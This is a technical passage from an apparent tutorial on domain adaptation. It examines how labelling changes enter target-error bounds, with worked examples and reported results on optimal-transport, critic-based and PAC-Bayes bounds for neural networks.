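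Cortes and colleagues find such negative results unsurprising. They point out that in Ben-David and Urner's counterexample, the best classifier in H has a source error of one half, and source labels are the learner's only information about the labelling. This objection is fair there, but it doesn't apply to the grid, where a threshold fits the source labels perfectly. In the survey by Redko and colleagues, all five impossibility results concern learners without target labels. The two hardness results that allow target labels are about estimation and sample size.

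### What the three forms of the term measure

The joint error, the labelling gap, and the loss between the best source and target hypotheses all depend on target labels, but they respond to different things. Suppose the inputs are uniform on [0, 1] in both domains, H contains only "always 0" and "always 1", and f_S is 0 on the lowest 40% of inputs and 1 elsewhere. We can then compare the three quantities under two target labellings, one identical to f_S and one that is 0 on the highest 40% of inputs and 1 elsewhere.

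| Term | Labels differ on 80% of inputs | Labels identical |
|---|---|---|
| Joint error | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Loss between the best hypotheses | 0 | 0 |
| Labelling gap | 0.8 | 0 |

"Always 1" is the best hypothesis for every labelling here, with an error of 0.4. The loss between the best hypotheses is therefore zero even when most of the labels change, which leaves the best target error as the only nonzero label-dependent term in the bound of Mansour and colleagues. The joint error is the same in both columns because it doesn't distinguish a change in the labels from a hypothesis class that is too simple.

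Only the labelling gap reflects the change, but it can overestimate the harm. The target error of "always 1" is 0.4 in both columns, but in the first column, adding the gap to the source error gives a useless bound of 1.2.

The gap is easy to estimate, though, if both labelling rules can be queried, for instance by having two teams of annotators label the same inputs. With yes-or-no labels and a random sample of 600 inputs, we can be 95% confident that the true gap is at most 0.05 above the share of sampled inputs on which the teams disagree.

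### Inputs that never occur in the source domain

The labelling gap on target inputs is the average of |f_S(x) − f_T(x)| over T, so it requires values of f_S at inputs that may never occur in the source domain. Chen and Xia (2025) point out in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* that these values are arbitrary. Changing f_S where the source has no inputs can change the gap without changing the source domain.

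Zhao and colleagues' example from the derivation of the bound shows how much the gap between the labelling functions can change with the definition of f_S outside the source domain. The source inputs lie in [−1, 0] and the target inputs in [1, 2]. The formula for f_S, "1 above −1/2", happens to assign 1 to every target input, which gives a gap of 1/2 on target inputs. If we redefine f_S on [1, 2] to match f_T, that gap becomes 0, and if we make it the opposite of f_T, the gap becomes 1. The gap on source inputs similarly depends on how f_T is defined there, so taking the smaller of the two gaps doesn't help.

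When the source and target inputs partly overlap, only part of the gap between the labelling functions is arbitrary. If 30% of target inputs lie outside the source's range, the data determine the gap on target inputs only to within 0.3. The zero gap for traffic inputs that include the day of the week is also a convention, since no weekday input has a weekend label.

The bound still holds for every extension of f_S and f_T that meets its conditions, but a user could not determine what number to put in from any sample of the two domains.

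### Pairing inputs by optimal transport

Chen and Xia's remedy is to compare labels at nearby inputs instead of at the same input. They use optimal transport, which pairs the source distribution with the target distribution so that the average distance between paired inputs is as small as possible. They also add a small penalty, β times the KL divergence of the pairing from an independent one. With β above zero, there is exactly one best pairing. It defines two quantities:

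- C_in is the average distance between paired inputs plus the penalty.
- C_lab is the average distance between the source label at x_S and the target label at x_T, over all pairs (x_S, x_T). For noisy labels, it uses the transport distance between the two label distributions.

If S = T and β = 0, each input pairs with itself, and C_lab is the ordinary labelling gap. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, keep this definition under a new name. Their bound is

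err_T(h, f_T) ≤ err_S(h, f_S) + L_h · L_out · C_in + L_lab · C_lab.

L_h limits how fast the model's output changes with its input. L_out limits how fast the loss changes with the output, and L_lab limits how fast the loss changes with the label. For absolute error, L_out and L_lab are both 1.

The proof bounds the change in loss for each pair, then averages over pairs. Moving from the source example to its target partner changes the model's output by at most L_h times the distance between the inputs, and it changes the label by an amount that C_lab measures. Each of these changes affects the loss by at most its size times the matching constant. The argument doesn't use a hypothesis class or the triangle inequality for the loss, so it also covers cross-entropy, provided the predicted probabilities stay bounded away from 0 and 1.

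In the two-interval example of Zhao and colleagues, every target input lies to the right of every source input, so the average distance is 2 for every possible pairing. Pairing x with x + 2 gives opposite labels and a C_lab of 1, while pairing x with 1 − x gives equal labels and a C_lab of 0. Any positive β selects the independent pairing, for which C_lab is 1/2. C_lab now has a definite value, but in this case the value comes from the tie-break and gives little information about the labelling. The bound is also vacuous for any model that fits the source labels closely, because its output must rise from 0 to 1 within an interval of length 1, which makes L_h at least 1 and the bound at least 2.5.

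To estimate C_lab, one pairs a labelled source sample with a labelled target sample and averages the differences between the paired labels. A bound on the target error also requires the Lipschitz constants, which are hard to find for large networks. Chen and Xia therefore often treat the network's features as the inputs and its last layer as the model.

Noisy labels make the estimate of C_lab too high, by up to the sum of the noise levels in the two domains. If the best possible forecaster has a root-mean-square error of 3 miles per hour in each domain, the estimate can be too high by 6 miles per hour, and more data would not remove this bias. The simplest estimate of C_in is also too high, with a bias that shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−1/d) for N inputs with d features. With 20 features, halving the bias takes about a million times as much data. Chen and Xia remove most of this bias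 by splitting each sample in half and subtracting the squared distance between halves from the same domain, which is due only to sampling error.

Anyone with labelled target data can also measure the target error directly. For a fixed classifier, 1,000 labelled target examples are enough to estimate the 0-1 error to within 0.04 with 95% confidence, without a Lipschitz constant. The transport bound is therefore more useful for diagnosis than for estimating the error, since it separates the effect of the inputs from the effect of the labelling.

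### How aligning the domains can raise the term

Many adaptation methods train a network to compute features that have the same distribution in both domains. This lowers the discrepancy but may raise the joint error, and unlabelled data are enough to check only the first of these effects. In the aligned version of Zhao and colleagues' example, the two domains have opposite labels at every point, so a classifier with a source error of 0 has a target error of 1, even though the discrepancy is 0.

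According to *Robust Domain Adaptation* (2020), this trade-off arises because the discrepancy is a maximum over classifiers, while the joint error is a minimum. When features discard information, a classifier can compute fewer functions of the original input, which cannot raise the discrepancy or lower the joint error. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) likewise warns that alignment can introduce an unobservable error.

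Alignment must also cause errors if the labels occur in different proportions. When the features have the same distribution in both domains, any classifier that uses them outputs 1 with the same probability p in both. Suppose jams make up 20% of weekday inputs and 10% of weekend inputs. The source error is then at least |p − 0.2| and the target error at least |p − 0.1|, so their sum is at least 0.1. Zhao and colleagues prove an information-theoretic bound of this kind for every method that learns aligned features. They also cite a case where such methods failed in practice to transfer from the handwritten digits of MNIST to the house numbers of SVHN.

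Koç, Soen and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Adaptation and Entanglement*, measure the harm for the current model instead of the best classifier in H. They use optimal transport to pair the model's source predictions with similar target predictions. For each pair, they compare the true labels behind the source prediction with the true labels behind the target prediction. The average distance between these label distributions is the label entanglement, E. For a metric loss and a model that can produce every output,

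err_T(h, f_T) ≤ err_S(h, f_S) + W + E,

where W is the transport distance between the source predictions and the target predictions. In the aligned example, the source error is 0. Both domains receive the prediction 1 half of the time, so W is 0 as well. The inputs with prediction 1 all have label 1 in the source and label 0 in the target, and the reverse holds for prediction 0, so E is 1. The bound equals the true target error.

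Training can reduce W without target labels, but it cannot control E. Koç and colleagues found in experiments that E can grow during training and lower target accuracy, depending on the combination of model, data set and optimiser. They illustrate this with Portraits, a set of photographs labelled male or female. The pairing matches a source image of one class with a target image of the other, and training pulls the two together.

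Alignment can still help. Chen and Xia tested two alignment methods on ColoredMNIST, a set of 70,000 digit images whose colours shift between domains, and found lower estimated bounds and lower test errors than with ordinary training. *Incorporating Importance Weighting in Optimal Transport Based Domain Alignment* proposes a compromise, aligning less strictly, on the grounds that exact matching can constrain a model unnecessarily and sometimes fails to improve it.

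### How reweighting can raise the term

Reweighting the source sample carries a similar risk, even though it does not change the features. Ben David and colleagues proved that reweighting can greatly improve the model for one task and badly damage it for another, even when the two tasks have indistinguishable training data.

We can build such a pair from the simulation by Mansour and colleagues in the previous section, where the correct label is 1 between −1 and 1 in both domains. Without reweighting, the classifier predicts 1 for inputs above −1, and its target error is about 50%. With reweighting, it predicts 1 for inputs below 1, and the error falls to 16%. Now suppose the target label is 1 for every input above −1. The learner's data are the same, but the unweighted classifier now makes no errors on the target, while the reweighted one is wrong on 66% of target inputs.

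In the second task, the joint error starts at 0.16, because the classifier that predicts 1 for inputs above −1 is wrong only on the source inputs above 1. Weights that make the source inputs exactly match the target reduce the discrepancy to zero, but they also emphasize the region where the labels conflict, which raises the joint error to 0.5.

### The price of target labels

The most reliable remedy is to label some target inputs. Cortes and colleagues remark that having a small labelled target sample "may in fact be the most realistic setting for adaptation". The simplest way to use this sample is to test the model on it. With 100 labelled target examples, we can be 95% confident that a fixed classifier's 0-1 error on the target domain is at most 0.12 above its error on those examples.

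A labelled target sample can also help with training. In *Best-Effort Adaptation*, Awasthi, Cortes and Mohri consider a learner with many labelled source examples and fewer labelled target examples. One of their motivating cases is speech recognition for speakers of vernacular English, for whom there is less training data. Their bound uses a one-sided labelled discrepancy,

dis(T, S) = the maximum over h in H of err_T(h, f_T) − err_S(h, f_S).

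This covers changes in the inputs and in the labelling at once, so the bound needs no joint error. Give each example a weight, with all the weights adding up to 1, and let w be the total weight on source examples. For weights fixed in advance and a loss between 0 and 1, every h in H satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

err_T(h, f_T) ≤ weighted training loss + w · dis(T, S) + 2·Rad + ‖q‖ · √(ln(1/δ)/2).

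Rad is the Rademacher complexity of the losses on the weighted sample, and ‖q‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The effective sample size is 1/‖q‖², so concentrating the weight on a few examples loosens the bound.

They also prove a matching lower bound. For any fixed weights, H contains a hypothesis whose target error is at least its weighted training loss plus w · dis(T, S), minus the sampling terms. Any bound that covers all of H must therefore include the labelled discrepancy.

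Suppose there are 10,000 source examples and 100 target examples, with equal weights within each domain and δ = 0.05. This example leaves out the complexity term, which behaves much like the last term, and assumes the training loss is the same for any weights. With only target examples, the last term is 0.122. If the labelled discrepancy is 0.05, putting 95% of the weight on the source lowers the total to 0.048 + 0.013 = 0.061. If the discrepancy is 0.2, any weight on the source raises the total, so the learner should ignore the source data. Source data lowers the total only when the labelled discrepancy is below about 0.12.

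The learner must estimate the labelled discrepancy from the same 100 target labels, which is difficult if the model class is rich. Such a class can fit almost any pattern on 100 examples, so it can contain a model that gets every target label wrong while doing well on the source. The estimate is then close to 1 whether or not the labelling has changed. A smaller class makes the estimate more reliable but may not contain a good model.

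### The price of an assumed limit

Without target labels, the user has to assume a limit on the labelling difference, and the guarantee depends on that assumption. It often helps to work backwards from the target error the application can tolerate. Suppose this is 0.2, f_T belongs to H, and the source error and the discrepancy are both 0.05. The guarantee is then sufficient if the labelling difference on source inputs is at most 0.1. Someone who knows the domain may be able to judge whether that limit is plausible, even if they couldn't have proposed one themselves.

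Even a small assumed difference between the labelling functions can make a guarantee useless. One example is Mansour and colleagues' theorem for kernel methods, from the section on losses. It compares a model h trained on the source with a model h' trained on the target. In its formula, r is the penalty weight, κ² bounds the kernel, M bounds the outputs and labels, and δ measures the labelling difference on the source sample.

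The proof uses the fact that each model minimises its own training objective. Let ‖Δ‖ be the size of h' − h, as measured by the penalty. Combining the two minimisation conditions gives

r‖Δ‖² ≤ disc + κδ‖Δ‖.

The last term comes from the average of (h' − h)(f_T − f_S) over the source sample. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this average is at most κδ‖Δ‖. If the discrepancy is zero, this gives ‖Δ‖ ≤ κδ/r. The two models' outputs then differ by at most κ²δ/r at any input, and their squared errors differ by at most 4M times that, or 4κ²Mδ/r.

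With δ = 0.1 and κ = M = 1, the squared errors of the two models differ by at most 0.4 when r = 1. When r = 0.1, the bound is 4, which is vacuous because outputs and labels between −1 and 1 cannot give a squared error above 4. For these values of κ and M, the theorem is informative only if the penalty weight r is larger than the labelling difference δ.

A large penalty also has a drawback, which we can show with an example that has an exact solution. Suppose the model is a single constant, the inputs have the same distribution in both domains, and the correct output is 0.9 in the source and 1 in the target. Minimising the squared error in either domain plus r times the squared constant gives that domain's correct output divided by 1 + r.

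| Penalty weight r | Source-trained model | Target-trained model | Largest difference in squared error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.34 | 4 |

The third result column takes the worst case over labels between −1 and 1. When r = 1, the two models are close together, but both are about half of what they should be. When r = 0.1, both are far more accurate, but the theorem guarantees nothing. As r falls from 1 to 0.1, the true difference roughly doubles while the bound grows tenfold.

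If f_T is not in H, Mansour and colleagues replace δ with the sum of two root-mean-square differences. The first is between k_T, the best target hypothesis, and f_S on source inputs, and the second is between k_T and f_T on target inputs. This sum resembles the joint error. It depends on H, so a limit on it is harder to justify from domain knowledge. In a third version, Cortes and colleagues replace the averages with the largest difference on any sampled input, so a single input with conflicting labels can dominate the bound.

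### How often the labelling changes in practice

Whether an assumed limit is reasonable depends partly on the kind of data. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, studied natural shifts in five tabular data sets and introduced a test bed called WhyShift. They found that changes in the labelling were the most prevalent kind of shift, although the literature mostly assumes covariate shift.

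*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* covers many more cases, with 7,650 shifts from one place to another in three tasks based on US census surveys. That is three times the number of ordered pairs among 51 places, so presumably each place appears in many of the shifts and the shifts are far from independent. The paper describes input shifts as dominant in vision and language. A plausible reason for the contrast is that a photograph usually contains everything a person needs to label it, while a census record leaves out much of what determines someone's income.

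Chen and Xia's clearest real example of a labelling change is also tabular. It comes from a public contest to predict the temperature at which mutated enzymes lose their structure, where thousands of participants struggled to find an effective solution. The data cover about 9,000 mutations in 180 enzyme families. Chen and Xia trained a small network on 60 families and treated each of the other 120 as a separate target. The estimated bounds mostly lay just above the actual test errors. Because the labelling term was large, they attributed the contest's difficulty to changes in the labelling between families. The size of that term is less certain than the direction of the result, because they chose the 60 source families for their low error in a preliminary fit, which left the harder families as targets. Noise in the measured temperatures would also inflate the estimate.

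## Compute a bound for a neural network and test whether it holds

Few of the bounds described so far have been computed for a neural network. *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz and Johansson, 2023) lists 25 published bounds for learners without target labels and reports that none was computed in full in its original paper. In 22 of the 25, at least one term depends on target labels even when the labelling is the same in both domains. Many also require a maximum over a class of networks, which nobody knows how to compute.

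### Why a discrepancy over all pairs is usually vacuous

Under the 0-1 loss, the discrepancy is 1 whenever some network in H can tell the domains apart perfectly, because that network and a constant one agree on every source input and disagree on every target input. This is often easy, for instance when the source images are photographs and the target images are sketches. A discrepancy of 1 makes the bound at least 1 for every model, even one that makes no target errors.

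The hypothesis-dependent discrepancy fixes one member of the pair to be the trained model h. But a large network can still match h on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs, which makes the discrepancy 1 again. Getting a useful number requires restricting the other member too.

The sampling terms are also a problem. Breitholtz and Johansson note that the VC dimension of a network with p parameters and l layers can grow like p·l·log(p/l). For 100,000 parameters in five layers, this is about five million, ignoring constants, which is far more than the number of examples in most data sets. A sampling term based on the VC dimension is then above 1 by itself.

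### Training a critic against the model

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, fix the trained model h and restrict its opponent to a simple class. For any other classifier k, they define the disagreement discrepancy

Δ(h, k) = err_T(h, k) − err_S(h, k).

Its largest value over k in H is the one-sided form of the hypothesis-dependent discrepancy. Suppose that one labelling function f holds in both domains. Then, by definition,

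err_T(h, f) = err_S(h, f) + Δ(h, f).

The last term is unknown without target labels, so they replace it with Δ(h, k) for a classifier k that they train to make this quantity large. They call k the critic. The procedure has four steps:

1. Freeze h and run it on inputs from both domains. Keep either the features from its last hidden layer or its logits, the scores (one per class) from which it picks its answer.
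2. Train a linear critic on these values, using h's own predictions as the labels. Cross-entropy on source inputs rewards the critic for agreeing with h, and a "disagreement loss" on target inputs rewards it for disagreeing.
3. Repeat this from several random starting points and keep the critic with the largest discrepancy on held-out inputs.
4. Using held-out data, add the measured discrepancy to h's source error.

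With n_S held-out source examples and n_T held-out target inputs, the result is

target error ≤ source error + Δ(h, k) + √( (n_S + 4n_T) · ln(1/δ) / (2·n_S·n_T) ),

which holds with probability at least 1 − δ if the assumption in the next subsection is true. Suppose h has a source error of 0.05, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of source inputs and 28% of target inputs. With 10,000 held-out examples from each domain and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.05 + 0.25 + 0.034 = 0.334. The last term grows quickly for small samples. One of the benchmarks has shifts with as few as 68 target images, and for those it is at least 0.18.

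The bound is usually lower when a linear critic takes the logits as input instead of the features, because the critic is more restricted. The logits are linear functions of the features, so any critic that is linear in the logits is also linear in the features.

### The assumption that replaces target labels

The assumption is that Δ(h, f) ≤ Δ(h, k), meaning that moving from source to target raises h's disagreement with the critic k by at least as much as its disagreement with the correct labels f. Rosenfeld and Garg point out that this is equivalent to the bound, apart from sampling error. The theorem is therefore useful only if the assumption is easier to believe than the bound.

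The bound assumes that some linear critic has at least as large a discrepancy with h as the true labelling function does. The labelling function itself need not be linear. The paper argues for this assumption on the grounds that nobody chooses the correct labels to make h fail. It also cites experiments in which a linear function of a network's features could still label shifted data well.

A one-dimensional version of their illustration shows both the gain and the risk. The source inputs are uniform on [−1, 1], and the target inputs are uniform on the two intervals [−3, −1] and [1, 3]. The model h outputs 1 above 0 and is correct on every source input. Each critic is a threshold classifier that outputs 1 either above its threshold or below it.

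- Over all pairs, the discrepancy is 1. The classifiers "1 above 1" and "1 below −1" both output 0 on the source, and exactly one of them outputs 1 at each target input.
- With h fixed, the best critic is "1 below −1". It disagrees with h on every target input but also on half of the source inputs, so Δ is 0.5 and so is the bound.

If the correct labels differ from h's predictions only on [1, 3], the target error is 0.5 and the bound is exact. If they also differ on [−3, −1], the target error rises to 1, but the bound stays at 0.5 because the source labels and all the inputs are unchanged. This second labelling function switches three times along the line, while a threshold classifier can switch only once. Deciding whether such a function is too contrived to worry about takes a judgement about the task, and unlabelled data isn't enough to make it.

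A change in the labelling breaks the assumption more easily. With two labelling functions, the same proof requires err_T(h, f_T) − err_S(h, f_S) to be at most Δ(h, k). If S = T, Δ(h, k) is zero for every critic, so the bound is the source error plus the sampling term, whatever the target labels are. One repair is to assume that the critic covers f_S and add the labelling gap on target inputs, which the triangle inequality for the 0-1 loss allows. The user must then get a limit on that gap from another source.

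### How often the bound held

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method on 11 image data sets, including everyday objects, satellite photographs and tissue scans from different hospitals. They trained networks with five methods. Two of these, DANN and CDAN, are domain-adversarial, meaning that they train the features so that the domains are hard to tell apart. The reported success rates are consistent with a total of 150 predictions, 60 for the domain-adversarial methods and 90 for the other three.

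The baselines estimate the target error from the network's confidence. Thresholded confidence, for example, sets a threshold so that the share of source examples with confidence below it equals the source error. The estimated target error is then the share of target inputs with confidence below the same threshold. In the table, a prediction "held" if the true error was no higher than predicted.

| Method | Average distance from the true error | Held, other training | Held, domain-adversarial |
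|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.106 | 12% | 2% |
| Thresholded confidence | 0.067 | 30% | 18% |
| Confidence optimal transport | 0.069 | 26% | 18% |
| Critic on features | 0.281 | 100% | 100% |
| Critic on logits | 0.150 | 99% | 75% |
| Critic on logits, no sampling term | 0.083 | 76% | 42% |

(The distances are for the 90 predictions without domain-adversarial training.)

An unbiased estimate would fall below the true error about half the time. These baselines did so in at least 70% of cases, so they were too optimistic, and they fell further below the true error as it rose. The critic's bound on the logits held in 89 of 90 cases and was about 0.15 above the true error on average. This is loose for a model with an error of 0.1 but still informative for one with an error of 0.5.

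Rosenfeld and Garg made a fairer comparison by adding a safety margin to each baseline's estimate, a constant tuned on the other data sets to reach a chosen success rate. With a goal of 95%, thresholded confidence held in 94% of cases, and its average distance was 0.15, the same as the critic's. The two differed mainly in the size of their failures: the adjusted baseline was too low by 0.09 on average when it failed, and the critic was too low by 0.001 in its only failure.

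The 99% figure probably overstates the method's reliability slightly, because the logits were chosen after the bound had stayed valid with them on these same benchmarks. Reducing the features further, to their leading principal components, eventually made many of the bounds invalid. The benchmarks are also image tasks in which the correct label rarely depends on the domain, so the results are weak evidence about tabular data, where labelling changes are common.

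Once target labels are available, one can sometimes confirm the assumption. If the measured target error is below the source error plus Δ(h, k) by more than a second sampling term, the assumption holds except with a small probability. With that probability set to one in a million, the test confirmed the assumption for 56% of shifts with at least 500 target images when using features, and 26% when using logits. The other cases are undecided, because a bound can hold without passing the test.

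### Why domain-adversarial training undermines the bound

If a critic has a large discrepancy, predicting "target" wherever it disagrees with h gives a good domain classifier. Domain-adversarial training makes all such classifiers perform poorly, so it also makes Δ(h, k) small for every critic, even when the target error is large. In the aligned example of Zhao and colleagues, a model with no source errors would get a bound equal to the sampling term alone, although its target error is 1.

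Rosenfeld and Garg predicted this failure from the form of the assumption, and the bound on the logits failed for a quarter of these models. The bound on the features never failed, but it was looser, with an average distance of 0.19.

### Discounting the overlap between domains

Mishra and Liu (2025) argue in *ODD* that the critic is often more pessimistic than necessary. Where the domains overlap, the source loss pushes it to agree with h and the target loss pushes it to disagree. They train a domain classifier and multiply each target input's disagreement loss by the classifier's estimated probability that the input comes from the target. This leaves little pressure on the critic to disagree with h on inputs that could come from either domain.

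This also requires assuming that h's errors in the overlap make up no larger a share of target inputs than of source inputs. That assumption can fail even if the labelling never changes. Suppose one type of morning makes up 10% of source inputs and 30% of target inputs, and a jam predictor is wrong on 20% of those mornings in both domains. Its errors there make up 2% of source inputs and 6% of target inputs.

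Their general theorem allows the labelling functions to differ:

err_T(h, f_T) ≤ err_S(h, f_S) + Δ(h, k*) + λ,

where k* is the hypothesis in H that attains the joint error λ. This is the bound of Ben-David and colleagues with the discrepancy evaluated at a single pair. Since k* belongs to H, a critic that truly maximised the discrepancy over H would satisfy the assumption automatically, and all the uncertainty about the labels would move into λ. But Mishra and Liu set λ to zero in the bounds they report. In practice their method therefore assumes a single labelling function, like the original.

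On nearly the same image benchmarks, and without domain-adversarial training, their version reduced the average distance on the logits from 0.153 to 0.119, but the bound held in 93% of cases instead of 99%. At δ = 0.01, sampling error should make the bound fail in at most about 1% of cases, so one of the assumptions probably failed for several shifts. They also tested the bounds on detecting toxic comments, where the target error was about 0.35. The original method gave a bound of about 0.42, and theirs gave about 0.37.

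### The usual losses train the wrong critic

A critic that falls short of the maximum makes the bound too low. In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (December 2025), Marchant, Cullen and colleagues proved that when there are more than two classes, the usual losses can cause this shortfall even with unlimited data and an unrestricted critic.

To see why, take an input with probability density s in the source and t in the target. Disagreeing with h at this input changes Δ in proportion to t − s, so the ideal critic disagrees exactly where t > s. Rosenfeld and Garg's disagreement loss is ln(1 + e^d), where d is the critic's logit for h's class minus the average of its other logits. With K classes, the best critic under this loss keeps the other logits equal, and the total loss at the input is

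s · ln(1 + (K − 1)·e^(−d)) + t · ln(1 + e^d).

At d = 0, the slope of this expression is t/2 − s(K − 1)/K. If the slope is negative, the minimum lies at a positive d, and the critic agrees with h. The slope is negative when s/t is above K/(2(K − 1)), which is 1 for two classes, 0.75 for three and close to 0.5 for many. With many classes, the trained critic should disagree with h on every input that is more common in the target than in the source, but it agrees on those that are less than about twice as common.

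Marchant and colleagues propose the loss −ln(1 − p) instead, where p is the probability that the critic gives to h's class. The total loss at the input is −s·ln p − t·ln(1 − p), which is smallest at p = s/(s + t). This value of p is below 1/2 exactly when t > s. They conclude that minimising the new loss maximises the true discrepancy for any number of classes.

That theorem can't be right as stated for three or more classes. Suppose there are three classes, and an input is 1.5 times as common in the target as in the source, so that the best p is 0.4. The loss depends only on p, so the critic may split the remaining 0.6 as 0.5 and 0.1, or as 0.3 and 0.3. With the even split, h's class still has the highest probability, so the critic agrees with h where it should disagree. The proof doesn't cover this case because it relies on the most probable class always having a probability above 1/2.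 A simple repair is to count the critic as disagreeing whenever p is below 1/2, and to have it output the most probable of the other classes. In training, the new loss raises the other logits in proportion to their current probabilities, so one of them tends to become larger than the rest. This may explain why the loss works well even without the repair.

In a rerun of the earlier experiments, the new loss gave a larger discrepancy than the old one in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. For domain-adversarial models, the number of failed bounds fell from 13 to 6. But with either loss, the bound failed more often than δ allows when δ was small.

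A separate experiment also included a loss by Ginsberg and colleagues. The next table summarises the results for 17 pairs of source and target domains. The true error averaged 0.39 across these pairs.

| Disagreement loss | Average bound | Bounds below the true error | Bounds equal to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ginsberg and colleagues | 0.47 | 5 | 0 |
| Rosenfeld and Garg | 0.71 | 0 | 3 |
| Marchant and colleagues | 0.80 | 1 | 7 |

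The bounds from the weakest critic look most attractive but fail most often. The new loss is safer on average but leaves seven of the 17 bounds vacuous, so better optimisation alone won't make these bounds useful. Its one failure was on a shift where the older loss gave a valid bound. Marchant and colleagues warn against reading much into any single pair, because they ran each one only once.

They also attacked the bound by slightly altering target images to raise the model's error without raising the critic's disagreement. With half of the images altered, the true error on one data set was 0.70, above the bound of 0.47 computed with the new loss. The argument that nobody chooses the target data to make h fail does not apply here.

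### Bounds that reweight the source error

Breitholtz and Johansson computed four bounds that involve no critic, using three network architectures. These are PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit the average error of networks drawn at random from a distribution. In practice, one draws a network by adding random noise to the weights of a trained one. The sampling term depends on the KL divergence of this distribution from a prior distribution, which must not depend on the data used to evaluate the bound.

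Their most useful bound weights each source example by T(x)/S(x), the ratio of its target probability to its source probability. If β is the largest weight and m the number of source examples used for evaluation, then for any γ between 0 and 1, fixed in advance,

average target error ≤ (weighted source error)/γ + β · (KL + ln(1/δ)) / (2γ(1 − γ)m).

With β = 11, m = 40,000, γ = 1/2, δ = 0.05 and a weighted source error of 0.05, the bound is 5.6 if the KL divergence is 10,000 and 0.16 if it is 100. An uninformed prior gives a very large divergence because training moves the weights far from where they started. The network was therefore trained briefly on part of the source data, the prior was centred on the resulting weights, and the bound was evaluated on the rest of the data.

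The experiments covered two tasks, one with handwritten digits and one with chest X-rays. Without the data-dependent prior, all four bounds were vacuous on both tasks. With it, some became informative. The tightest bound overall included a term that requires target labels. The weighted bound was the tightest of those that don't require target labels.

The test conditions were unusually favourable. Each pair of domains was built by mixing two data sets in known proportions, so the labelling was shared, every target input could also occur in the source, and β was about 11. The weights were also treated as known exactly. If one domain were photographs and the other sketches, no valid weights would exist, but a critic would still output a number. Where the conditions do hold, the weighted bound has the advantage of needing no assumption about how complicated the labelling function is.

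The bound and the target error usually did not reach their lowest values at the same point in training, so these bounds are a poor guide to when to stop training. The evidence on using them to choose between architectures was inconclusive.

### Checks on a computed bound

The following checks apply to a critic-based bound for a classifier with K classes.

1. Compare the bound with 1 − 1/K, the error of uniform random guessing. A bound above this level is of little use, and a bound of 1 or more is vacuous. If the sampling term is responsible, more held-out data will help. If Δ(h, k) is responsible, they won't, and a critic on the logits may give a lower bound at a greater risk of failure.
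2. Train a domain classifier on the same features. If its accuracy on balanced held-out data is a, then a critic that copies h where the classifier predicts "source" and contradicts it elsewhere has a discrepancy of 2a − 1. An accuracy of 0.8, for example, gives 0.6. If the linear critic reaches only 0.1, either its form is too restrictive or its training went badly.
3. Retrain the critic with another disagreement loss and more starting points, and keep the largest held-out discrepancy. If it rises noticeably, the earlier bound was too low. It is also worth plotting the critic's agreement with h on source inputs during training. Rosenfeld and Garg found that a slow, uneven rise often went with bounds that were too low, because the features left the critic too few options.
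4. Look for reasons to doubt the assumption itself, such as domain-adversarial training, an adversary who can choose the inputs, or a missing variable that affects the labels. In the last case, add an assumed limit on the labelling gap and report it with the bound.
5. Label a random sample of target inputs that played no part in computing the bound. With 100 labels, a measured error more than 0.12 above the bound shows with 95% confidence that the bound has failed. If a stronger critic doesn't raise the bound enough to cover the error, the likely cause is a change in the labelling or a labelling function too complicated for the critic to match.

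## Decide which of two models is more robust when the labelling changes

Sometimes a user only needs to know which of two models will cope better with a change in the labelling. The comparison is simplest when the labels change but the input distribution does not. The discrepancy between the input distributions is then zero, and the comparison depends only on the distances between the models and the two labelling functions. This section assumes S = T until the experiments below, so err(h, g) denotes the expected loss between h and g on the shared inputs, and the labelling gap is err(f_S, f_T).

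### The largest possible error change

For a metric loss and any model h,

| err(h, f_T) − err(h, f_S) | ≤ err(f_S, f_T).

The proof applies the triangle inequality twice. First, err(h, f_T) ≤ err(h, f_S) + err(f_S, f_T), so the error can rise by at most the labelling gap, err(f_S, f_T). Because the loss is symmetric, swapping f_S and f_T shows that the error can fall by at most the same amount.

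A model that fits the source labels exactly reaches this maximum, because its source error is zero and its target error is the whole gap, err(f_S, f_T). A model with a small source error e comes close. Its target error is at least the gap minus e, so its error changes by at least the gap minus 2e. For example, if the gap is 5 miles per hour and the source error is 1, the error changes by between 3 and 5.

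The earlier argument about two possible target labellings applies here too, so a model's source and target errors add up to at least the labelling gap. If a model's error is the same in both domains, that error is at least half the gap.

### A model that leaves out the unstable part

Sun and colleagues use this inequality to argue for traffic forecasters with a built-in equation for how traffic moves. The source labels are F + G_S and the target labels are F + G_T, where F is the stable local part described in the first section (here including the current speed) and G is the part that changes.

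They compare two hypothesis classes. H1 contains models that see the whole history at every sensor, and H2 contains models that see only the current speeds nearby. They make two assumptions:

1. Learnability: some model in H1 equals F + G_S, and some model in H2 equals F.
2. Symmetry: over the source inputs, the distribution of G_S is symmetric about zero.

Let H1* be the models in H1 whose error against F + G_S is below some ε1, and let H2* be the models in H2 whose error against F is below some ε2. The paper's Theorem 3 states that, if the loss satisfies the triangle and reverse triangle inequalities, the labelled discrepancy of H2* is at most that of H1*. This means the largest error change among the restricted models (H2*) is no larger than among the full models (H1*).

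The proof has three steps.

1. Every model in H1* has an error change of at most err(G_S, G_T), which is the labelling gap, since F cancels for losses such as absolute error.
2. The model F + G_S belongs to H1* and has an error change equal to the gap, so the labelled discrepancy of H1* is exactly the gap.
3. Every model in H2* also has an error change of at most the gap.

The theorem is correct, but step 3 doesn't use any property of H2*. The proof would still work if H2* were any other set of functions, even one containing only a constant forecast of 50 miles per hour. It also doesn't need the symmetry assumption or the assumption that H2 contains F.

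The theorem also compares worst cases over two sets, while a user is comparing two particular models. If the full model has source error e, its error change may be as low as the gap minus 2e, so the restricted model's change can exceed it by up to 2e.

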